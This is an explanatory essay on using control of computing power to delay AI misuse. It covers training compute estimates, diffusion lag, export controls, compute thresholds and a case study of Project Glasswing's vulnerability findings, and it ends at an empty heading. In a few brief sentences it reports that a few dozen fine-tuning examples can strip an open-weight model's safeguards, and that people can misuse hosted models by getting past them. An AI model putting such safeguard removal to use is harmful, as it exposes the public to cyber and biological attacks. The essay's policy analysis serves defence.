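# Controlling computing power to delay AI misuse, and what evaluations and monitoring can add

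## Compute, misuse and the timing of access

Compute governance is the use of rules about computing power to influence who develops and uses artificial intelligence. Governments do this mainly by controlling exports of advanced chips, and some have also required developers to report their largest projects. One purpose is to limit misuse, which here means people using AI to cause harm deliberately, chiefly through cyberattacks and biological weapons. Training a leading AI model takes so much computing power that few organisations can do it. A government that controls the supply of chips may therefore be able to influence who gets a dangerous capability, and when.

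### Training a model and running it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOPs, each one an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training a leading model takes more than 10^25 of them. During training, chips process a very large body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions.

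Developers commonly estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter in use, for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, a model the company Reflection published in November 2026, uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, the first main stage. The estimate for that stage is therefore 6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 mark. The run still occupied 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, took about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks.

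The finished model runs on four to eight chips. On eight, pretraining alone would have taken some 46 years.

The gap between training and inference comes partly from the amount of work and partly from how tightly the chips must be connected. During training, the chips must keep exchanging their corrections to the parameters, so they need a fast shared network. Inference handles requests separately, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the batches of data need no close link to one another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a single running copy needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Most AI compute nevertheless goes to inference, because popular services run many copies at once. Someone planning an attack does not need to serve the public, but the chips they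 can get still limit how many copies they can run.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips make a better point of control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and can draw dozens of megawatts. Whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Anyone with access can count them and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms control the supply chain. When the paper was written, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A finished model, by contrast, is a file that costs almost nothing to copy and can run on a handful of chips that nobody is monitoring.

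### Two dates and the lag between them

For misuse, the two dates that matter are when a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, first has a dangerous capability and when people whom no developer oversees can first use it. The time between them is the diffusion lag. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call much the same interval a "critical period", and Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, writes of "adaptation buffers". During the lag, only a few companies have the capability, and governments know whom to ask about it.

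*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there should be a lag. In its model, a developer invests a sum *i* in compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* the money buys, so *b* = *f*h(*i*). The quality of the algorithms determines what performance *p* those operations produce, so *p* = *f*a(*b*) = *f*a(*f*h(*i*)). Both functions rise over time as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, so a fixed budget buys more performance each year and a fixed level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

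Suppose a capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it some time later, and eventually an individual does too. By then the largest developer has newer capabilities that nobody else has. This simplified model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Dropping the last one matters most for misuse, because most people who use a capable model did not train it.

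The first date is also hard to pin down, because a model can have a capability for some time before its developer finds out. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after release. Dangerous capabilities also don't always begin in expensive general models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which surpassed human performance at predicting protein structure with less than 10^23 FLOP of training. A specialised biological model trained with that little compute could be dangerous despite using far less than frontier models.

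### How capabilities reach misusers

A would-be misuser can train their own AI model. The model of falling costs describes this route, which is the only one that a limit on training compute directly affects.

Using a downloaded model takes far less compute than training one. Reflection needed thousands of chips to make Beam, but anyone who downloads it needs eight at most. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's model-testing body), reports that a few dozen training examples can remove such a model's safeguards in minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that malicious users can then work without oversight, though many people will lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards. A limit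 on training compute affects access through downloads only if it binds the developer who would have released the weights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on capability at lower cost. It is an ordinary technique, and Reflection used a form of it to merge several specialised versions of Beam into one. An outsider who can query a leading model can also try to distil it without the owner's consent, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists distillation among the threats that governance should address. Distillation still requires training, so a compute limit is somewhat relevant, but a limit that governments set with frontier runs in mind may be well above what the distiller needs.

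Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train a model. Sastry and colleagues describe outsiders hacking into a developer's systems and insiders passing the weights on. They expect the thieves to be criminal enterprises or hostile states, which are hard to monitor and care less about legal penalties. Protection against theft depends on the developer's security, whatever the rules on compute.

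Finally, a person can misuse a hosted model, which runs on its developer's machines and is used over the internet, by getting past its safeguards. This can happen on the day of release. Such access is incomplete because the developer can still notice the misuse and close the account, whereas a downloaded or stolen copy is permanently out of reach. But this oversight only works if the developer notices an attack while it is being prepared. One route can also help attackers use another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

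The second date is when the first of these routes opens. A control that closes one route lengthens the lag only if the others are slower. Delaying training by a year does little to prevent misuse if somebody releases or steals a model with the capability within six months.

### Controls, and which date each could move

Chip export rules require suppliers to obtain a licence before they send advanced chips to listed countries. They delay the second date by making it slower and more expensive for developers in those countries to train a model that others already have. If those developers would have released the weights, the delay extends to everyone who would have downloaded them. Until recently the American rules dealt with physical shipments, so a Chinese company could rent the use of chips abroad that it could not buy. The US Department of Commerce acted against this in November 2026. According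 to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.

Know-your-customer checks require cloud providers to establish who is renting their compute and who owns that customer. These checks also affect the second date, since export rules achieve little if an excluded buyer can rent under another name. The November rule relies on them by requiring suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

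Reporting duties require a developer to tell the government about any training run that uses more compute than a threshold set by law. Reporting does not change either date by itself, but officials learn from the reports where a new capability is likely to appear.

On-chip mechanisms build a restriction into the hardware. Heim and colleagues discuss chips that could connect at high speed to only a few others, which would make them useful for modest jobs but poor for a large training run. No such chips existed when they wrote. The second date would come later if only some buyers received these chips, and both dates would come later if everyone did.

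A cap on training forbids any run above a set amount of compute. It is the only control aimed directly at the first date. Where it works, it also delays every route to the second date, because nobody can release, distil, steal or misuse a model that does not exist. However, in the equation above, a cap fixes only *b*, the number of operations, while *f*a keeps rising as algorithms improve, so developers can reach higher performance over time under the same cap.

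A cap on computing power can delay a capability without lengthening the lag between its first appearance and misusers' access to it. If a cap postpones both dates by two years, the world gains two years, but defenders have no more time than before to study the capability in a working model before misusers have it. Export rules, where they succeed, lengthen the lag without changing when the capability first appears.

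These controls depend on information from evaluations and monitoring. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something specific, such as complete a simulated attack on a computer network. A good evaluation establishes the first date, or at least shows that it has passed, so that a developer or government knows when to tighten security, restrict access or warn the people who will have to defend against the capability. It provides no information about models that the testers have never seen.

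Heim and colleagues point out that data-centre operators can already monitor how many chips each customer uses, what type they are, when they are used, and how much internet traffic passes through. This often suggests whether the customer is training a model or running one, because a cluster that serves users needs constant traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. Monitoring can reveal a large training run before there is a model to test, but it cannot establish what the resulting model will be able to do. Eight chips running a downloaded copy of a model are also far too few to stand out.

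### Three positions

Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities and, where defence is inherently hard, to delay it by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

Others hold that preparing defences and controlling access to models matter more, for two reasons. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that efforts to stop the spread become less feasible as developers multiply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues from the history of nuclear weapons that extraordinary controls are very costly.

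The remaining position is that only a cap on training works. It rests on a claim in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very difficult once malicious actors or the public have its weights.

The positions overlap. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to existing strategies, and Heim and Pilz ask for defences as well as delay. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on questions of fact. These include how long a dangerous capability stays with a few developers without special government action, and how much longer chip controls keep it there. They also include whether training compute identifies the models that most need testing, and whether the tests give warning early enough for anyone to act. The last question is what monitoring of chips and data centres can reveal. It matters most to the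 case for a cap, since governments are unlikely to hold back their own developers unless they can check on those in other countries.

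## The case that compute controls buy time

Supporters of using compute controls against misuse accept that dangerous capabilities will spread. They argue that a few large companies will have each capability first, that control over chips helps governments notice this and sometimes delay the capability's spread, and that defenders can use the interval. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the part of AI development that governments can best control, and Pilz and colleagues explain why the interval exists. Heim was a lead author of both papers.

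### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues grade the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties that make chips a good point of control. In the table, "excludability" means how easily the holder of an ingredient or model can keep others from accessing it.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
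| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The grades are judgements, but most of them have a simple reason. Only one user can occupy a chip at a time, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A hacker can keep a copied dataset but loses the use of a data centre's chips as soon as the owner notices the break-in. Skilled people are hard to control because civil liberties rightly limit a government's power over where researchers work and what they think about.

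Controls on AI chips can also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Controls on these chips need not affect phones, laptops or games consoles.

Governments usually regulate how people use a product, not how companies develop it, but Sastry and colleagues give reasons to treat AI differently. A single copy of a model runs on so little compute that officials could not find every copy. The harm may also spread far beyond the place where the model runs, since someone who uses a model to design a pathogen can send the design anywhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards, and prefer ordinary penalties for the rest.

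Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which had an obvious stake in how governments regulate large developers. Heim and colleagues point this out themselves and say that it is healthy to be suspicious for this reason.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for control over compute. The first, visibility, means knowing who can build advanced models. Public information is usually enough to tell roughly which companies and countries have large amounts of compute. The paper also considers an international registry, in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip, and a physical identifier would tie each record to its chip. Chip factories are so difficult to build that unregistered chips would be hard to make in secret. Visibility matters for misuse because a government can use it to decide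 which companies' models to test.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. Export controls do this by denying compute to some buyers. Governments can also subsidize compute, for example for defensive tools, so that the tools are ready before the threats they protect against. This approach is called differential technological development.

Enforcement means using compute to make people follow rules. A cloud company could require a customer to submit the results of a safety audit before a large deployment. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop if the licence lapsed. A large training run could require cryptographic signatures from several parties, just as nuclear weapon locks require more than one authorised person. Sastry and colleagues call the hardware proposals highly speculative and warn that attackers could use a remote off-switch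 to shut down the computers it was meant to govern.

Visibility is the most practical of these uses because governments could get much of it through reporting rules, without new hardware. The argument that compute controls buy time also depends on visibility more than on the other uses.

### How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz and colleagues combine the two functions in their model, *f*h for hardware prices and *f*a for algorithms, into a single function, *f*c, which they call compute efficiency. Performance is then *p* = *f*c(*i*), where *i* is the investment in compute.

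On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, *f*c is a rising curve, and each improvement in hardware or algorithms moves it up and to the left. A given level of performance then requires less investment, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect). The two always occur together because both follow from the same movement of the curve. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had already described both effects for training data, and Pilz and colleagues applied the idea to compute.

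Performance here means a measured score, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing working software. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes a certain level. In the paper's example, the large compute investor, a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, reaches such a "Capability X" first. A secondary actor follows, perhaps a company that trains models for its own products without trying to lead the field, and then an individual or a small research group. Pilz and colleagues expect the same order for dangerous and harmless capabilities.

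The paper puts no numbers on its curves, but the lag can be calculated if the cost of reaching X falls by a constant factor *g* each year. A developer whose budget is *r* times smaller than the leader's must wait for the cost to fall by a further factor of *r*, which takes (ln *r*)/(ln *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The image classifier mentioned earlier became about 200 times cheaper to train in four years, so *g* is about 3.8. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.7 years behind, and one with a hundredth is 3.5 years behind.

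By the same formula, an export control that doubles what an excluded developer pays for each operation, through smugglers' margins or inferior chips, puts the developer another (ln 2)/(ln *g*) years behind, or about six months. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that rate, doubling the price adds a similar delay of about seven months. The added delay is the same however far behind the developer already was, and it shrinks if algorithms or hardware improve faster.

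Real progress is less regular than the formula. Pilz and colleagues note that image classifiers improved unevenly, through separate innovations, so a single published discovery could end a lag that looked likely to last another year.

Leading developers' budgets have also grown. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. These developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues conclude that both trends widen the leaders' advantage. However, when a leader spends more, it reaches Capability X sooner without changing when a small group can afford X, so the lag is longer only because it started earlier. When a leader keeps a better algorithm secret, smaller developers have to wait longer.

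### What defenders could do with the lag

If large spenders encounter dangerous capabilities first, testing their models shows early what many others will later be able to do. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require large developers to test for these capabilities and share the results. Suppose a developer learns that its new model can find exploitable flaws in widely used software. Once it tells officials, they know that developers with less money will later have the same ability, and software companies can use the model to find and fix the flaws before then.

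Preparing for biological attacks may have little to do with AI. Governments can control laboratory equipment and require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, so that someone who obtains dangerous knowledge from a model still can't make the pathogen.

Large developers' second advantage in defence is that they own enough chips to run many copies of a model, so they can search more software for flaws than an attacker with a few chips can. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use compute for defence too. They note that some hardware is too small or too common to regulate, and that people will be able to do more with this "ungovernable" compute every year. Governments could direct the compute they do control towards defences against its misuse.

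Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may have little commercial reason to build defences, in which case governments would have to pay for them. A tool that protects a sensitive network also needs access to that network, and perhaps permission to act without waiting for human approval. Protecting people from AI-written manipulation might require reading their private messages.

Cheaper AI can help defenders too. Tucker and colleagues argue that the net effect on misuse depends on whether attack or defence is easier in a given field, how quickly people adopt protective measures, and whether attackers' or defenders' abilities improve faster. Their example is automated detection of software flaws, which attackers can use to break into systems and developers can use to find flaws before they release a product.

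Sharing information lets defenders use more of the lag before other developers catch up. If a developer takes six months to discover what its model can do, everyone who needed to prepare loses those six months. Pilz and colleagues also write that sharing information would extend the critical period. Strictly, it doesn't, because telling a government about a capability doesn't slow the developers who are catching up.

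### Where the model stops working

In the model, more performance always brings new capabilities, but in some fields it doesn't. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. Once performance reaches such a ceiling, further improvements do almost nothing for the leader, and everyone else catches up. A defender with the best model then has no better tool than the attacker, although the defender may still be able to run far more copies.

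Release and theft cause more trouble, because they let people get a model without paying to train it. When Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023, people who could never have paid for the training run got the model at once. The lag in such a case is the time until the release, regardless of anyone's budget. Pilz and colleagues therefore urge frontier developers to give their parameters only to responsible researchers. Espionage may shorten the lag most for the most dangerous adversaries, because states can afford to steal a model. States that can't steal one may be able to train one nearly as good.

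Attack may be much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that the balance varied widely and that missiles probably favoured the attacker. Biology may be similar. An excellent protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A year of warning is less useful in such a field, because there may be no adequate defence to build in that time. Pilz and colleagues therefore ask governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread of such capabilities before they appear. Protection then depends more on delay, so released or stolen model weights do more damage.

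### Delaying the spread or the first appearance

Most of Pilz and colleagues' recommendations concern the spread of capabilities. In their model, the leader reaches Capability X as soon as its budget allows, and testing, information sharing and restricted access to parameters take effect after that.

They also consider delaying the first appearance of a dangerous capability. They think frontier developers could agree to pause when one of them finds a capability that is too dangerous, but that this would work only while few developers had it. Because the access effect keeps adding developers who could break the pause, a long one would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute. Even then, they write, full control "may remain an elusive goal". In their conclusion, they say governments may have to prepare moratoria on research that could lead to intolerably dangerous models.

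Sastry and colleagues discuss in more detail ways of slowing the whole field, which would postpone both dates. A government could set a quota on the number of AI chips produced each year. One or more governments could instead buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and control their release, as some countries do with oil reserves. In the paper's illustration, the managers of this "compute reserve" review the evidence every six months. If progress seems too fast for society to adapt, they release only half of what buyers ordered and keep the rest until at least the next review. Developers could still use the chips they already owned and keep improving their algorithms, so progress would slow but not stop.

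Sastry and colleagues describe these schemes without endorsing them. A quota would raise prices and discourage investment in new factories, and a reserve would give its managers great power over an entire technology. They leave open whether anyone should have that power, and say they disagree among themselves about which of the paper's mechanisms are desirable at all. Both papers support the claim that compute helps governments learn when dangerous capabilities first appear and influence what happens afterward, but neither argues that governments should now delay that first appearance.

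### A control that weakens over time

Sastry and colleagues concede that falling costs eventually defeat the controls. Controls on compute work best when a capability takes a great deal of compute, when compute is expensive, and when training has to happen in one large data centre. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, and better hardware makes compute cheaper. New methods of dividing a training run among several sites may also reduce the need for a single large data centre.

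The controls may even shorten the time they remain effective. A country that can't buy foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, the supplying countries lose their influence. Stricter rules for large training runs also give developers a reason to find ways to use less compute, although they already have a very large commercial incentive to do so.

Supporters of compute controls mainly reply that although any particular level of ability takes less compute to reach over time, the most capable models of the day keep needing more. As long as extra compute continues to improve models, a small number of companies will build the best ones, and governments can regulate those companies. An article in Just Security applies this argument to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for efficient training. It argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can move further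 ahead if they apply the same improvements to their tens of thousands of chips, so DeepSeek's success makes compute more important.

This is a good answer to who will lead the field, but a weaker one on misuse, where the absolute level of capability often matters more. Someone who attacks a hospital's computers needs a model good enough to break in. A better model elsewhere does not help the hospital unless somebody has used it to repair the hospital's software. The leaders' advantage reduces misuse only to the extent that they, or the governments that oversee them, use it to build defences that reach the people at risk.

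Supporters therefore defend the controls as temporary. Pilz and colleagues say that oversight of large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed Heim about that era and "what has to come after", a phrase from the full title. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. A temporary control can still be worthwhile because defences are likely to be weakest when a capability is new.

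How long the control lasts is an empirical question, and early evidence was thin. In response to claims that American export controls had already failed, Heim and Huang pointed out in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss* that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023. That was a fair point at the time, but three years after the restrictions began, they can be judged by their results.

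## The case for preparing defences and controlling access instead

Critics and supporters of compute controls agree that any given AI capability becomes cheaper to reach over time. Some critics conclude that a legal limit measured in FLOP will soon direct officials to the wrong models. Others conclude that attackers will eventually get capable models whatever governments do about chips, so most of the effort should go into making attacks fail.

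### Hooker on compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, examined two of them. A 2023 White House executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act set the other at 10^25. Neither text includes a reason for choosing its number. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the model developer Cohere, concluded that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for any fixed number to work.

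Much of her evidence is about small models. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average score of the best entries with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Some of this progress comes from better training data, distillation, and training models to follow instructions. A new architecture could change the relationship between computing power and performance again.

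However, these comparisons sort models by parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model can use a great deal of compute. BLOOM was also about two years older than Aya 23. The comparison shows that thresholds go out of date, but not that the model trained with less compute is likely to be the more dangerous of two from the same year.

Hooker also objects that a count of training FLOP misses what happens after training, when users can let a model reason for longer, search for information or use other software. Someone could paste sensitive biological data into a long prompt without changing the count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that extra inference might make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it. The gain has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of the compute if given 100,000 times the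 usual amount. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The White House order set a lower compute limit of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker uses it to show that a limit can be both too broad and avoidable. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the limit by a factor of six but did not appear more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

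To set a threshold correctly, officials would need to know which abilities appear at which scale. Formulas that relate compute to performance have held up only for predicting how well a model continues a text, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Hooker grants that coding ability has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been erratic. Since cyberattacks depend heavily on code, her objection to thresholds may be stronger for biology than for hacking.

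A fixed limit also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Hooker would replace the fixed limit with a relative one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for specific risks they worry about, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The European Union similarly defines poverty relative to median income. This approach is weaker against misuse because a model that could help someone attack a hospital this year will drop out of the top 10% as others overtake it, even though it will still be just as useful to the attacker.

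Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept that thresholds are imperfect and regard them as one tool among many, supplemented by capability tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been trained with the most compute. Both replies defend compute as a way to choose which models to examine. Hooker's critique is weaker against export controls, because a developer without enough chips can't do a large training run, whatever threshold the law sets.

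### Fixed capabilities and a moving frontier

In a 2025 essay, Toner accepts that compute is a good guide to the frontier. But she objects that stopping a novice from hacking the power grid means restricting a fixed level of capability, which takes less and less compute to reach. She compares this with an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, export controls may limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement.

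Toner would therefore use the diffusion lag, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", to prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure understand the coming threats and change how they work. Software companies could build the best models into defensive products before attackers have equally good ones, and governments could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not an expert in the field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

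She also supports some delay. Developers already keep their newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, and she thinks this delay is valuable. Better forecasts would give defenders more time, because they could start preparing before a capability arrives. But she opposes a permanent attempt to keep dangerous models from spreading, which she expects to become more invasive and less effective every year.

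Bernardi and colleagues describe in more detail what defenders could do. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, a person uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Compute controls and restricted access act on the first two steps, and defenders can act on the other three through adaptation.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which the paper calls avoidance. For defence, it can train staff and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files, so that the attempt is more likely to fail. For remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones, so that the files are less useful if they are stolen. Remedies for an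 attack on infrastructure would include backup power for hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the grid.

Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeat a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, and measuring whether it worked. The first step would draw on reports of large training runs, so the cycle relies partly on compute governance. The cycle can also be very slow. Societies, for example, took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

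Toner admits that a buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer. Overhauling the security of power and water companies may also be extremely difficult.

### What restrictions cost

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard chip export controls as a modest intervention, but they object to the restrictions that a serious attempt to stop AI capabilities from spreading would lead to. Because rivals and open-weight developers catch up within months, a government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to license new models, then restrict open weights, and perhaps limit who could use hosted models. They point to the American government's attempts to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation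 of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

Restrictions on releasing models also concentrate power. Bernardi and colleagues list broader participation in decisions, more competition and outside scrutiny among the benefits of open-weight models. If governments end those releases, a few companies and officials decide who may use the best systems. An article in Lawfare warns that government review without clear standards may reward companies for good relations with officials as much as for safety. Such a review can also miss the risks of models that companies use only internally.

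Making a tool scarce also hurts defenders. Programs that find flaws in software by feeding it malformed input have outperformed human testers for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more than attackers from these programs because defenders had better access to the software they were testing. They concede that defenders did less well in the early days of the internet, when for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. In biology, removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but Bernardi and colleagues note that it would also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease.

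Licensing and limits on open models cause most of these drawbacks, while export controls on chips cause fewer. Restricted release has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the developer decides which defenders get help first.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to the proposals by Toner and by Bernardi and colleagues. It had concluded from tests that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. At the launch, Anthropic said such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

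The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

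Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. Repairs to these projects went much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the company's count in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the same dashboard in November. The totals for candidate flaws come from Anthropic's May report and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The last row is calculated by subtraction.

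| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Disclosed but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of disclosed flaws doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number awaiting a patch roughly tripled. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month over the period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The situation may be somewhat better than this, because Anthropic says it misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and many of the flaws are minor.

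The number of people available limits how fast flaws can be fixed, because someone has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, write a patch and check that the patch breaks nothing else. In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It then released a tool that let maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves.

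This moved some of the work onto the volunteers, and every false report takes a maintainer's time away from real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. One project isn't enough to establish the overall error rate, and Anthropic's own figures are much better. By May, outside specialists and its own staff had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating.

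VulnCheck, a security company that has followed Glasswing from the start, is much more critical of the project. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 37,966 findings, and calls the result a "staggering failure". That comparison is too severe, because Anthropic has disclosed only a fraction of its findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Still, the ledger lists 217 fixes and the dashboard lists 629, which is a reason for caution about both figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

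If Schneier is right, restricted access gave the partners less of a head start than Anthropic supposed. One of the company's own figures lends his view some support. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these businesses were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. It doesn't say how serious the flaws were, so the figure can't be compared directly with Mythos's results. Still, the figure suggests that defenders can do a lot with an ordinary model if they have staff and authority over the code, and that overworked maintainers may gain little even from a much more capable one. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

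OpenAI also restricted the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. In October it ran a different, unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that this model found 2,300 candidate bugs and produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine, at about $1,279 each. These figures don't measure what Astra's selected users achieved. OpenAI says it is reporting the bugs and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. Supplying a patch with the report saves maintainers from having to write one, as many Glasswing reports required, although they must still review it.

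### From a patch to a protected computer

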